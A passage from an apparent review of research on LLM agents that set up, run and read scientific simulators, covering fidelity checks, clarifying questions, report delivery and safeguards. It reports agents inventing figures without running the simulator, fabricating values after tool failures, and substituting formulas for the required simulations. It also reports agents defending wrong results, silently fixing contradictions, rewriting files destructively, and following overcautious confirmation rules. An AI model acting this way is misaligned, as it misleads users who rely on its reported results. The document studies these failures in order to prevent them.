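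Working examples can also mislead an agent. *PhyNiKCE* (2026), which describes another fluid-dynamics agent, notes that a search based on similar wording can return a simulation of a cyclone when the user wants "homogeneous isotropic turbulence", an idealised flow with the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. The two have incompatible physics, so an agent that adapts the cyclone example starts from the wrong problem.

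The third failure, a harmful correction, occurred while Taverniers and colleagues were developing their agent. The LLM rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings about events, the entries that schedule what happens during a simulation. The rewrite also deleted the event that drove the solver, and GEOS exited without taking a time step.

When the user supplies the input file, the agent now lets the LLM propose only a small edit to a named part. Ordinary code rejects any edit that breaks the format or removes required content. In tests, a single edit repaired each of three deliberately damaged files, and two sound files stayed unchanged. Taverniers and colleagues chose faults that their repair routines could handle, so these tests don't show how often repair works in general.

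### What each check can catch

In the GEOS study, one request was to inject carbon dioxide at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days and then monitor the site without injection until day 3,650. The LLM wrote input files that set the rate to 10 or 5 kg per second and didn't stop injection on time. Injecting 10 kg per second until day 3,650 would have put 12.5 times the requested amount into the site. The simulations still passed the mass-balance check because the increase in stored carbon dioxide matched the amount injected in the simulation.

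Catching this error requires a fidelity check, which tests whether the inputs or results match the request, because a check on physical laws cannot detect it. Taverniers and colleagues use five kinds of check in all.

| Check | What it compares | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The file's structure with the simulator's format | An attribute that GEOS no longer accepts | A negative rock density |
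| Admissibility | Input values with physical and numerical limits | A negative rock density | The storage rock's permeability given to the sealing layer |
| Input fidelity | The inputs with the request | Injection at 10 kg per second instead of 2 | A bad choice for something the request leaves out |
| Physics | The results with physical laws and limits | Stored carbon dioxide that doesn't match the amount injected | Injection at the wrong rate |
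| Output fidelity | The results with the request or a reference run | Carbon dioxide still increasing after injection should have stopped | A leaky seal that hasn't yet affected the results |

The mistaken epidemic run would pass most of these checks. Its infection rate of 0.05 is a positive number in the right field, and the three population shares always add up to one. An input-fidelity check would catch the mistake, because 0.05 is 25% of the original rate and the officer asked for a 25% cut, which would leave 75%.

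Taverniers and colleagues tested what the later checks miss by themselves. They skipped the input checks and put seven faults into a valid file, one at a time. Five made GEOS stop or fail a physics check. A negative rock density got through because the physics check on density covers only the fluid. The other undetected fault gave the sealing layer the same permeability as the storage rock, and the results matched those of the correct file over the simulated period. Catching this fault requires comparing each layer's permeability with the request. One of the study's input checks is too loose to catch it, because it passes if any permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value, regardless of layer.

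After the injection failure, the developers added code that builds the injection schedule and checks it against the request. All five new attempts passed, and the amount injected was correct to within one part in a million.

A fidelity check also needs a correct statement of what the user asked for, and an LLM usually has to extract that from the request. If the agent has already misread "by 25%" as "to 25%", it may record 0.05 as the requested rate. The check then compares 0.05 with 0.05 and passes.

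Song and colleagues had each model write down its understanding of a request and then write an input file. A program reliably listed the differences between the two, but it could not identify which one was wrong. The model then revised the file using the list. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, this worked worse than telling the model to check its own file. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse, the model had removed a reported discrepancy and introduced new errors, because its written understanding of the request was wrong. When the researchers corrected that understanding using an expert's version, the program's list became more useful than self-checking for all three models.

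A second LLM could compare the inputs with the original request instead. Taverniers and colleagues tried this on 12 pairs of files, each with one sound version and one that contradicted the request. The second LLM found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 sound files and sent the other 11 to a human, so it would have saved very little work.

Asking the original agent to justify its result may be worse still. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of LLM-assisted simulation, describes agents that defend an incorrect result with sophisticated, internally consistent physical arguments, and that defend it more strongly when prompted further.

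### Defaults that nobody chose

Every setting the user doesn't mention still needs a value. When the rules in the GEOS agent supply one, the software records the component, the field, the value and the reason in a log. The log leaves out values the LLM filled in, because nothing in the file shows whether a number came from the request or from the model. The agent can apply a default without the user's approval, so the log helps only if somebody reads it.

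JutulGPT logs the assumptions that its LLM makes, but it missed an important one. While building a reservoir model, the agent called a function that sets the fluid densities and, by default, makes the fluids compressible, meaning that their density changes with pressure. The agent never considered this default, so compressibility appeared neither in the log nor in the three descriptions of the model that it wrote afterwards.

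Lie and colleagues gave each description to a fresh agent and asked it to rebuild the model. One agent made the fluids compressible, as in the original, and the other two made them incompressible. In the original model, water and oil formed a complicated mixed pattern, but with incompressible fluids, the denser water ran underneath the oil and along the permeable bottom layer.

Lie and colleagues call this the tacit-assumption gap, and they don't expect better models alone to close it. The simulator's developers can help by making the program print every default it applies. For example, an SIR program could print "contact reduction: lasts until the end of the run", and the health officer would see at once that the duration was a choice.

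### Asking the user

The agent can also ask about missing details before it starts. For that same reservoir model, the user asked JutulGPT for a dome shape with three rock layers and told it to ask about important decisions. Lie and colleagues report that it asked about rock porosity, fluid viscosity and well details, among other things, before writing any code. For each one it proposed a value and gave a reason. The user replaced the constant porosity with one that varied randomly. Proposing a value makes a question easier to answer because the user can simply accept it.

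*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) makes clarifying questions a separate stage. Its agent operates Abaqus, a program that engineers use to calculate stresses and deformations. In the paper's example, an LLM without this stage was asked to model a cube under compression. It immediately wrote a 193-line script for a 10 mm steel cube compressed by half a millimetre, though the user had not specified the size, material or load.

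With the stage in place, the agent drafts a description of the problem and compares it with a checklist. For the cube, it asked about the size, material, load, supports and desired output. It starts planning only after the engineer has confirmed the description. At this point the agent asks only for enough information to choose a modelling approach, and leaves finer details until they come up.

MarkovSim came within 10% of the reference answer in 16 of 18 runs on six standard problems. It consulted the engineer about seven times per run, and the engineer simply approved in four out of five of these consultations. All 27 corrections concerned what the engineer wanted, such as the direction of a load, rather than how to operate the software. This suggests that a person's attention is best spent on the meaning of the request.

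The evidence for that is limited, because another LLM played the engineer, and Lei and colleagues did not test the system without the question stage. The simulated engineer also approved one result in which a stress had the right size but the wrong sign.

Models often don't ask about missing details without being told to. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks that lacked important details and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, they were on average about halfway through the work. An agent that asks this late in a simulation task may already have used hours of computing time on the wrong simulation model.

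Models miss many of the gaps in a request even when instructed to look for them. Somasekharan and colleagues removed information from simulation requests and had an LLM play a user who knew the missing details. The best of five models, GPT-5.2, recovered all the missing details by asking the user in 52.7% of cases. In fluid mechanics, no model recovered them all in more than 29.8% of cases. The models did worst on numerical settings and on the choice of governing physics.

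The models also fixed problems without mentioning them. When requests about differential equations contained contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the correct specification in 31.5% of cases, but in those cases it never raised all the contradictions with the user. A silent fix may be right, but the user has no chance to object when it is wrong. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may ask more readily.

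Asking the user for missing inputs lets the agent accept any request, but it takes the user's time and assumes the user knows the answer. A health officer can say how long a cut in contacts will last, but probably has no opinion about the simulator's time step.

### Showing the inputs and limiting the choices

A simpler option is to show the user the inputs before the run. For the epidemic, the line "infection rate: 0.20 to 0.05 per day, down 75%" would be enough. An ordinary program should produce this line from the input file, because an LLM that misread the request could repeat its mistake in the summary. This works for any request, but the user has to read the inputs and notice the mistake. Few people would read a full GEOS file, so the program would have to pick out what changed and which defaults it applied.

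A fixed form reduces the number of possible mistakes. It could have a field called "reduction in contacts, in percent", where the LLM enters 25. Ordinary code would then multiply $\beta$ by 0.75, so the LLM wouldn't have to work out the new rate. Short forms can work very well. Grid-Mind, an agent for power-grid studies, filled in its four fields perfectly. But the user can ask only for what the form allows. An SIR form with a single contact rate can't express "close the schools but keep the workplaces open", and if the agent forces that request into the one available field, it creates a new translation error.

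Rule-based construction, as in the GEOS study, can handle more complicated requests than a form because code derives many settings from a few parameters. Taverniers and colleagues also tried it with OpenFOAM, a fluid-dynamics simulator, on a heat-transfer problem that needs 56 consistent input files. An LLM given a complete working example wrote only about 43 files and produced no runnable case in five attempts. When code supplied the missing files, all five ran and passed their checks.

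The drawback is that someone has to write and test new rules for each new kind of physics. For anything the rules don't cover, the agent must let the LLM write the input or stop and ask for help. The GEOS agent stops in at least one case. The tested version of GEOS cannot combine a well inside the model with faults that it generates during the run, so if a request requires both, the agent passes it to a human before writing the input file.

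## Reading the simulator's output

An agent that enters the right inputs can still answer wrongly if it picks the wrong number from the simulator's output. In the epidemic example with contacts unchanged, the largest share of the town infected at one time is 15.3%, and the share ever infected is 79.7%. If the agent reports 79.7% as the peak, the health officer will prepare for 79,700 people infected at once instead of 15,300. The opposite mistake would lead the officer to expect 15,300 infections over the whole epidemic instead of 79,700.

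### Similar numbers side by side

The SIR program's daily table contains other numbers that the agent could mistake for "the share infected". On the day of the peak, 50.0% of residents are still susceptible, 15.3% are infected and 34.7% have recovered, so half the town has caught the disease by then. Units can cause errors too. If the program prints the peak as 0.153 and the agent reads that as 0.153%, it will tell the officer to expect 153 infected people.

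Agents make the same kinds of mistake with PHREEQC, the water-chemistry simulator. A domain expert who reviewed wrong answers for Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had confused total alkalinity, a measure of how much acid the water can neutralise, with the concentration of bicarbonate, which is only one contributor to it. GPT-5.2 miscounted the forms of an element in a solution, although the output listed them all. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up study, an agent had to name the mineral that dissolved the most. It chose talc because the output showed 23.333 moles of it, but that was the amount present at the end, not the amount that had dissolved.

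Some answers don't appear in the simulator's output, so the agent has to calculate them from it. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 problems about simulating the motion of atoms. To find how fast a substance diffuses, for example, the agent has to plot how far the particles have spread over time and measure the slope. For 50 of the problems, the agents received correct simulation outputs and only had to work out the final quantities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 72% of these.

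When the same two models also had to set up and run the simulations, they solved 20% and 44% of these problems. Setting up the simulation therefore caused more failures than reading the output, but reading also caused many. People with some training can do both. Five graduate students simulated 50 of the benchmark's systems from the same descriptions and files, and all 95 of their results agreed with the reference values.

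An agent can also write a short program to extract the answer. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) compared this with direct reading on 1,298 questions about data from real web services, such as hotel listings and company filings. All 15 models did better with programs when the question required filtering the data or combining many entries, but 10 of the 15 did better by reading when they only had to look up one value. A program therefore suits finding the peak of an epidemic, which requires comparing several hundred daily values, while direct reading suits looking up the recovery rate printed at the top of the report. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may read long data more reliably.

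### Ways of delivering a report

A PHREEQC report can be very long. In a reference set of 200 trials, one per question, Zhang and colleagues found a median length of about 11,500 characters and a maximum of 846,800. Of these reports, 163 had at most 100,000 characters, and the other 37 had at least 369,000. A simulation also writes several files, including a log and any extra output files the agent requests in its input.

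Developers have to decide how much of this the LLM should receive, and in what form.

| Delivery | What the agent receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted in (inline) | The report itself, cut if it is too long | Uses a lot of the text that the LLM can take in at once, and the cut may remove the answer |
| Table of contents | Section headings with line numbers; the agent asks for the lines it wants | Takes extra steps, and the agent may not open the report |
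| Keyword search | File names and sizes; the agent searches the report for words or patterns | The agent has to guess the simulator's wording |
| Summary of key figures | A few values chosen in advance by the developers | Can't answer questions about anything left out |

Kleiman and colleagues used summaries for their business simulations. In the PHREEQC studies, the agent received the report itself, but only the first and last 50,000 characters if it was longer than 100,000. Cutting the middle of an epidemic simulation's output could remove the peak. The agent would still see the final total of people ever infected, but the highest daily figure it saw might be well below the true peak.

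An agent may not request the rest of a shortened output. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to outside services and shortens long replies. The agents could request the rest of a shortened reply, but in these logs they never did. That result didn't hold in two other collections of logs. In a separate experiment, Petrova and colleagues found that accuracy depended on whether a list included the file the model needed. Moving that file to the top of the list more often barely changed accuracy.

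Saving results to a file avoids the cut but can lower accuracy. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) asked agents 116 questions about long past conversations. With GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, accuracy was 93.1% when keyword-search results appeared directly in the conversation and 55.2% when the same kind of results went to a file that the agent had to open. This was the largest drop among ten combinations of model and software. The study did not establish the cause.

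For PHREEQC, the effect depends on the model. In the earlier comparison of six models, the agents with PHREEQC received a table of contents. Zhang and colleagues also tested the same agents with the report pasted in. The next table shows results for the 158 questions that passed the later audit. Its last column uses all the repeated trials, so it is more reliable than the difference between the two single scores.

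| Model | Report pasted in | Table of contents | Change with a table of contents, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 87.3% | −0.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.1% | 91.8% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 75.3% | +0.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 57.0% | −7.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% | 57.0% | −11.3 points |

For the first three models, the table of contents reduced the amount of text the LLM had to process by 11% to 57% on the original 200 questions, with no detectable loss of accuracy. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did clearly worse with the table of contents. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* attributed this to the less capable models being unable to navigate a structured report reliably. The explanation is plausible, but final scores alone can't confirm it, because an agent could also answer wrongly after simulating the wrong thing, or after finding the right number and not using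 it.

### Build, exposure and closure

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, the follow-up study, separates these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues used the 11,007 re-run simulator calls and the logs of what the agents had read to settle three points about each trial on a question with a numeric answer:

- *Build*: did any of the agent's own simulations print the correct value?
- *Exposure*: if so, did that value appear in something the agent read?
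- *Closure*: if the agent saw the value, did it answer with it?

Write $p$, $s$ and $c$ for the share of trials that pass each step, counting only those that passed the step before. If $u$ is the share of all trials in which the agent answered correctly without the value in view, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,s\,c + u.$$

The method needs no human or LLM judge. To check the re-runs, Zhang and colleagues compared 5,009 of the new reports with the originals. All but 38 were identical, and those 38 differed only in the order of their lines. The labels are less certain because a program assigns them by matching numbers, and the same number can appear in a report for a different quantity. The researchers read 58 of the numeric trials and agreed with the program on 52.

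GPT-5.2 shows how the formula works.

| | Build ($p$) | Exposure ($s$) | Closure ($c$) | Product ($psc$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report pasted in | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 59.8% |
| Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 46.7% |

These rates cover the 137 questions with numeric answers. The overall accuracies for the same trials were 67.7% and 58.0%. These accuracies are higher than the products because they include correct answers given without the value in view and cover the other 21 questions, which ask for a name, a comparison or a count.

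Build is the weakest step in both rows. In more than a third of trials, GPT-5.2 never computed the right value, so better reading could not have supplied it. But build hardly changes between the rows, while closure falls by 13 points. With the other two rates held at their pasted-in levels, the fall in closure alone would have brought the product down to 51.7%, which accounts for most of the drop. Zhang and colleagues divide the loss among all the terms, and attribute 7.7 of the 11.4 points that GPT-5.2 lost on numeric questions to closure and 2.5 to exposure.

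The table of contents therefore had little effect on what GPT-5.2 computed. It mainly made the model less likely to give the right answer once it had seen that answer.

### How 2.75065 became 2.750

Question 121, for example, is about the pH of water with a little sulphuric acid. Option A is 2.750 and option B is 2.751. PHREEQC's report prints 2.751, so the answer is B.

GPT-5.1 set the simulation up correctly. In the input file, it also asked PHREEQC to write the pH to a separate file, `sel.out`. The simulation succeeded, and the agent received a list of the output files and a table of contents for the report. The report was only about 7,000 characters long, and the table of contents listed the section containing the pH, which was on line 120. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. Instead, it opened `sel.out`, which gave the same pH with more digits, as 2.75065. That rounds to 2.751 to three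 decimal places, but GPT-5.1 truncated it to 2.750 and answered A.

When the report was pasted into the conversation, the same model read 2.751 there and answered B.

Zhang and colleagues call it *evidence substitution* when the agent answers from output it defined itself without opening the simulator's standard report. With a table of contents, all three GPT models did this often.

| Model, with a table of contents | Trials where the agent read no part of the report | Times it chose the cut-off value when rounding would have been right |
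|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 26 of 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | 19 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 15 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 1 of 35 |

The last column counts only trials like question 121, where the agent saw a number that rounds to the right option but matches a wrong one if its last digits are cut off. The GPT models seem to have been matching digits. They chose the wrong option in 72% of cases where the longer number began with exactly the same digits as that option, but in only 39% of cases where the number and the option were written in different notations.

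Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read its own output files, in 63% of trials, but it usually opened the report too and almost always rounded correctly. So reading its own file doesn't by itself make an agent less accurate. The GPT models lost accuracy because they relied on their own files and then copied the number incorrectly.

Evidence substitution can also cause an exposure failure when the agent's own file doesn't contain the requested quantity. In some trials, the file held the logarithm of a substance's activity (its effective concentration), and the agent answered from that. In 17 trials, GPT-5.1 computed the correct value but never read it, and in 14 of those it had skipped the report.

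A developer who looked only at overall scores would miss GPT-5.4's problem with the table of contents. When given one, GPT-5.4 lost about ten points through exposure and closure, roughly as much as GPT-5.2. But it also computed the right value more often, which made up for part of the loss, and its accuracy over all trials was almost the same with either form of delivery.

### Testing the explanation

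The evidence so far links skipping the report with wrong answers, but the two forms of delivery also differed in other ways. The agents wrote new simulations each time, and their instructions discouraged further reading when the report was pasted in but required it when they were given a table of contents.

To remove these differences, Zhang and colleagues took GPT-5.2's logged trials and stopped each one just after its first successful simulation, before the model had seen the result. This was possible for 131 numeric questions. They then continued each trial in two ways, once with the report pasted in and once with a table of contents. The instructions, files and remaining steps were the same, and the agent could not run the simulator again. Over three repeats, GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents. The difference of 9.4 points (95%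 interval 4.6 to 14.5) can only come from how the report was delivered. It was just as large for reports short enough to paste in whole.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three fixes. They gave one group of agents a rounding rule against cutting off digits. They told another group that the report was authoritative and that they should take the value exactly as printed. In a third version, the software pasted in any report of up to 100,000 characters and gave a table of contents only for longer ones. The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

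| Help added to the table of contents | Skipped the report | Chose the cut-off value | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 11 of 15 | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| Rounding rule | 55.1% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Report named as authoritative | 0.0% | No such cases | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| Short reports pasted in | 5.3% | 6 of 12 | 94.9% | 67.9% |

The rounding rule did not help; agents kept skipping the report and cutting off digits. The instruction that named the report worked because the report already prints each value to the same number of digits as the options, so the agent had nothing to round. That instruction raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 81.6%, about eight points above its score with either form of delivery.

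The size of GPT-5.2's gain is uncertain. It is 3.5 points relative to the comparison trials in the table, which went unusually well, and 7.9 points relative to all the trials with an ordinary table of contents. The changes in closure and in which file the agents read are much clearer.

Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that the loss is "not a rounding error on its own", but rounding does account for most of GPT-5.2's loss. When they counted every cut-off value as correct, GPT-5.2's loss shrank from 8.4 points to 2.8. GPT-5.1's shrank only from 10.8 to 8.5, so most of its loss has some other cause. Even with the report named as authoritative, GPT-5.1 stayed about five points below its pasted-in score, although that gap could be due to chance.

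These results largely replace the explanation that agents navigate reports poorly. An agent can't get lost in a report it hasn't opened, and only one of 30 losses the researchers read by hand involved going to the wrong section. Navigation was a problem for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which often ran out of steps. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the table of contents mattered mainly because it gave them a choice of files, and they often chose badly.

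### How far the result carries

Evidence substitution hurt accuracy because of how the multiple-choice questions were designed. The difference between a pH of 2.750 and 2.751 doesn't matter to a chemist, and 2.75065 is a more precise answer than either. When Zhang and colleagues removed the options and asked GPT-5.4 for the number, it still skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions and answered from its own file. It got 57% of those right, compared with 65% of the questions where it had read some of the report. The two groups contained different questions, so even this small gap may not be due to the choice of file.

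For a health officer, a cut-off digit would be harmless. It would be more worrying if the agent requested a small custom file with the wrong column. If it requested the share ever infected, the file would show only 79.7%, while the full report would also show the peak. The PHREEQC trials with the wrong quantity in the agent's file are closer to this case, but they were much rarer than the rounding errors.

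It is also unclear which models still behave this way. The study tested only closed models, available only through their developers' services. The GPT models ran without a reasoning-effort setting and the Claude models without extended thinking, so explicit reasoning might remove the effect. The study also tried only one wording of each instruction. Newer models still report wrong values from simulations that finish without an error. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, such trials made up 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures and 38% of GPT-5.5's, although these figures also include simulations that the agent had set up wrongly.

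Developers can easily check their own agents by logging which file each answer came from. If an agent often answers from a file it defined itself, one sentence naming the right file may be enough to stop it. Writing that sentence, unlike pasting in short reports, requires knowing which output is authoritative. That is easy for PHREEQC but may not be for a simulator with dozens of output files.

### Turning numbers into events

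Another approach is to change the output before the LLM sees it. A simulation of moving objects produces a trace, a list of every object's position at every time step. The trace for a pool shot may contain thousands of numbers, even when the user only wants to know whether the ball bounced off a cushion before it went into the pocket.

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) uses small programs to find such events. Each program looks for one pattern, such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound", and marks the time steps where it occurs and the objects involved. The LLM then reads a short list of labelled events instead of the positions.

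An LLM writes these detector programs in a process modelled on evolution. It proposes many versions, a scoring function ranks them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The score is

$$\nu = \rho + \eta - \lambda - \psi.$$

The first term, $\rho$, is high if simulations in which the objects move in similar ways also get similar event lists. The second, $\eta$, is high if the detector finds something that the existing detectors don't. The last two terms penalize long programs and slow ones. No one has to label examples by hand, though a person can suggest the names of the patterns.

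Memery and Subr tested this on three sets of physics puzzles, with 12 patterns for each. The model chose an action, saw what happened in the simulation and tried again, up to ten times. It saw images of the result in one condition, and only the starting image and the list of events in the other. The table gives the success rates for Qwen3.6 27B, using pattern names supplied by people.

| Puzzle | Images | Starting image and events |
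|---|---|---|
| Pot a ball at pool | 49.4% | 86.5% |
| Remove objects so that a ball falls out of the scene | 45.4% | 55.5% |
| Place a ball so that two objects touch | 13.2% | 22.2% |

Pattern names suggested by an LLM worked about as well on two of the three puzzles and slightly less well on the middle one. The event lists were also shorter, so the model needed 964 tokens (the pieces of text an LLM processes) instead of 5,505 to summarise a pool shot. A hundred people who watched videos of the simulations rated the event-based summaries as more accurate.

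These gains are large, but they are measured against images. The tests did not include a model that received the raw positions, or one that could write its own program to search them, so they don't show how much better events are than raw positions. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, wrote sets of pool detectors without the evolutionary search. With these, a related Qwen model succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 81% with the evolved detectors, so a developer could get much of the benefit with far less work.

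For the epidemic, a detector could mark the day when infections peak and print "largest share infected at one time: 15.3%". Another could print "share ever infected by the end: 79.7%". With the name and unit beside each number, the agent would be less likely to confuse the two, and it wouldn't have to search several hundred rows.

However, the detectors can be wrong, and an LLM that sees only their output can't tell when they are. Memery and Subr report that some detectors fire at slightly the wrong time or place. In one of the puzzle sets, the time between recorded frames varies, and some candidate programs treated the distance an object moved between two frames as its speed. The scoring function didn't reliably remove such errors, because it rewards detectors that distinguish between simulations, and a physically wrong detector can do that too. A set of detectors also works for only one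 simulator environment, so developers have to build and check a new set for each.

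## Numbers stated without a usable simulation result

An agent can also give the health officer a peak that appears in no simulation report. It may never run the simulator, or it may get back an error or half a file and make up what is missing. It may also receive the right figure but replace it with one from memory. The answer can read exactly like one from a finished run, so the officer has no way to tell.

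### Answering without running the simulator

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that studies requests to connect a new power plant or a large consumer to the electricity grid. When asked how much load bus 14, a connection point in a standard test network, could take, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without calling any tool. The simulator found a limit of 3.9 MW, so the invented figure was about 33 times too high. Shamseldein reports that models trained to reason occasionally invented figures in this way.

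The software around a model can cause the same problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without executing a single call in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The closed models had 469 runs in which no tool call was executed. In 462 of these, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the request, so the user received the model's guess at what the tool would return.

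This kind of failure is easy to fix, because the software can end the model's turn as soon as it requests a tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with the standard function-calling format. The study's rates depend on the software as much as on the models, which are now old.

Newer models also skip tool calls. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, on 750 tasks that required a tool, in fields such as finance and medicine, and let the models decide whether to call it. The best model skipped the call in 11.8% of tasks and the worst in 28.5%. A skipped call doesn't always lead to an invented number, since the model may decline to answer.

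Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls on these tasks, though a fault in reading the model's output may have contributed for one of them. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values, so an opening such as "According to the epidemic simulator" is not evidence that the simulator ran.

Agents may also invent results when the tool they need is missing. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on tasks that an agent should sometimes refuse or query. In one task, the agent had to use a particular tool to check the availability of disaster-relief supplies before submitting a request, but the researchers had removed that tool. Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls. It reported quantities that didn't match the environment, such as 450 emergency medical kits, and gave an ID for a request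 it had never submitted. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three ways to continue, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. Among the 25 cases the paper describes, only Gemini 3 Flash invented a complete response in this way.

A subtler version is when the agent replaces the simulator with something easier. In four runs of *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, GPT-5.6 models submitted results from a formula or their own short program instead of the required simulation. Such numbers can be right, as with the formula for the epidemic's peak, but a user can't trace them to a simulator run.

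### Grid-Mind's safeguards

After the 127 MW answer, Shamseldein added safeguards around the LLM. The agent now handles each message as follows:

1. Ordinary code checks whether the user is asking for a maximum capacity. If a necessary detail is missing, such as whether the connection is a solar farm or a factory, the agent asks for it. Otherwise the code runs the capacity search itself, without waiting for the LLM to request it.
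2. For other connection requests, the code again checks for missing details and asks for them with a fixed clarification prompt.
3. If neither check ends the turn, the LLM takes over and can make up to five rounds of tool calls. Its instructions forbid it to state a specific figure for the network unless a simulation in the conversation produced it or it is a well-known published standard.
4. Before the user sees the reply, a scan looks for numbers without support and adds a warning if it finds any.

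The capacity search repeatedly halves the range of possible capacities. To search between 0 and 500 MW, it first runs a full grid study at 250 MW. If the network fails, the next study is at 125 MW, and if it passes, at 375 MW. After nine halvings, the remaining range is just under 1 MW wide.

Forced routing is the strongest of these safeguards because the LLM can't skip a call that ordinary code makes. But the code only recognises questions that combine a phrase about capacity with a particular bus, or that ask for the best bus. A question like "How big a data centre could we put by the old mill?" would probably go to the LLM instead.

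The scan in step 4 is weak because it doesn't compare any number with a simulation result. It looks for text patterns, such as a number followed by "MW", ignores numbers near phrases that mark them as published standards, and checks whether an analysis tool ran during the same turn. If the agent calculated the network's voltages once and then made up a capacity of 127 MW, the scan would let the answer through. It might also miss a number that the model phrases unusually, as Shamseldein acknowledges. When the scan flags a number, it leaves the number in the reply and adds a note telling the user to request a simulation.

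Shamseldein tested the whole agent with DeepSeek-V3 on 50 requests. The agent chose the right tool, or rightly chose none, in 84.0% of them, and it read 100% of the scored details correctly. Neither score measures whether the figures in the replies matched the simulator's.

The tool-selection score mostly reflects the clarification prompts. The agent made eight errors, five of them on requests that already contained every necessary detail. Shamseldein attributes most of the errors to overcautious rules that made the agent ask for confirmation. But those rules also kept the agent from guessing. When Shamseldein tightened them, the number of correct responses to 15 requests with a missing detail rose from two to all 15.

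A separate experiment switched off forced routing and the scan. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each answered eight capacity questions, and both still ran the capacity search every time. Neither invented a figure, so the experiment couldn't show whether the safeguards reduce invention. The instruction against inventing figures was still in place and may have been enough to prevent it. Eight questions are also too few to detect an occasional fault, since a model that invents one answer in ten would invent none in eight questions 43% of the time. Forced routing did cut DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 seconds to 28.

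### When a call returns nothing usable

Making the agent call the simulator doesn't help if the call fails and the agent answers anyway. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,024 items about fictional company systems, such as a request for a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool, and the tool always returned one of eight kinds of unusable result, however often the model retried. The main results cover 688 items. The other 336 asked for something the tool didn't offer, so an agent could honestly blame the tool's limits.

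Sethi and colleagues count two kinds of reply as dishonest. In a fabrication, the model presents a value that the result can't support, either by inventing one or by passing on corrupted text as if it were the answer. In an unfaithful refusal, the model gives no value but blames a rule or limit that doesn't exist. Nearly all the dishonest replies were fabrications.

The next table shows the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study. The model was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each row covers 86 items.

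| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| The placeholder "[REDACTED]" | Success | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
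| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The model always told the user about the failure when the tool reported an error, but it often failed to notice the problem by itself when the tool reported success. The 45.3% figure may overstate the danger to a user, because it would include replies such as "The balance is [REDACTED]", which nobody would mistake for a real balance.

Overall, 97 of 688 replies (14.10%) were dishonest. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, the rate was still 10.17%. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard instructions of nine widely used agent frameworks, and none covered what the model should do when a tool fails.

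Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction that required the model, before answering, to write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED if the tool had returned nothing usable. Dishonest replies fell to 0.87% (6 of 688). Two other instructions, which told the model to verify the result but gave it no way to declare a failure, left the rates at 4.51% and 6.54%. They conclude that the model mainly needed a permitted alternative to answering.

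Software can also read the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, its reply was honest more than 99% of the time. Nearly half of the replies that omitted the line contained a fabricated answer, so a developer could reasonably block any reply without a status line.

The improvement was measured on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, so its size may not carry over to current models. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the replies. Three other models also fabricated less when told to verify the result, but the reduction was statistically significant for only two.

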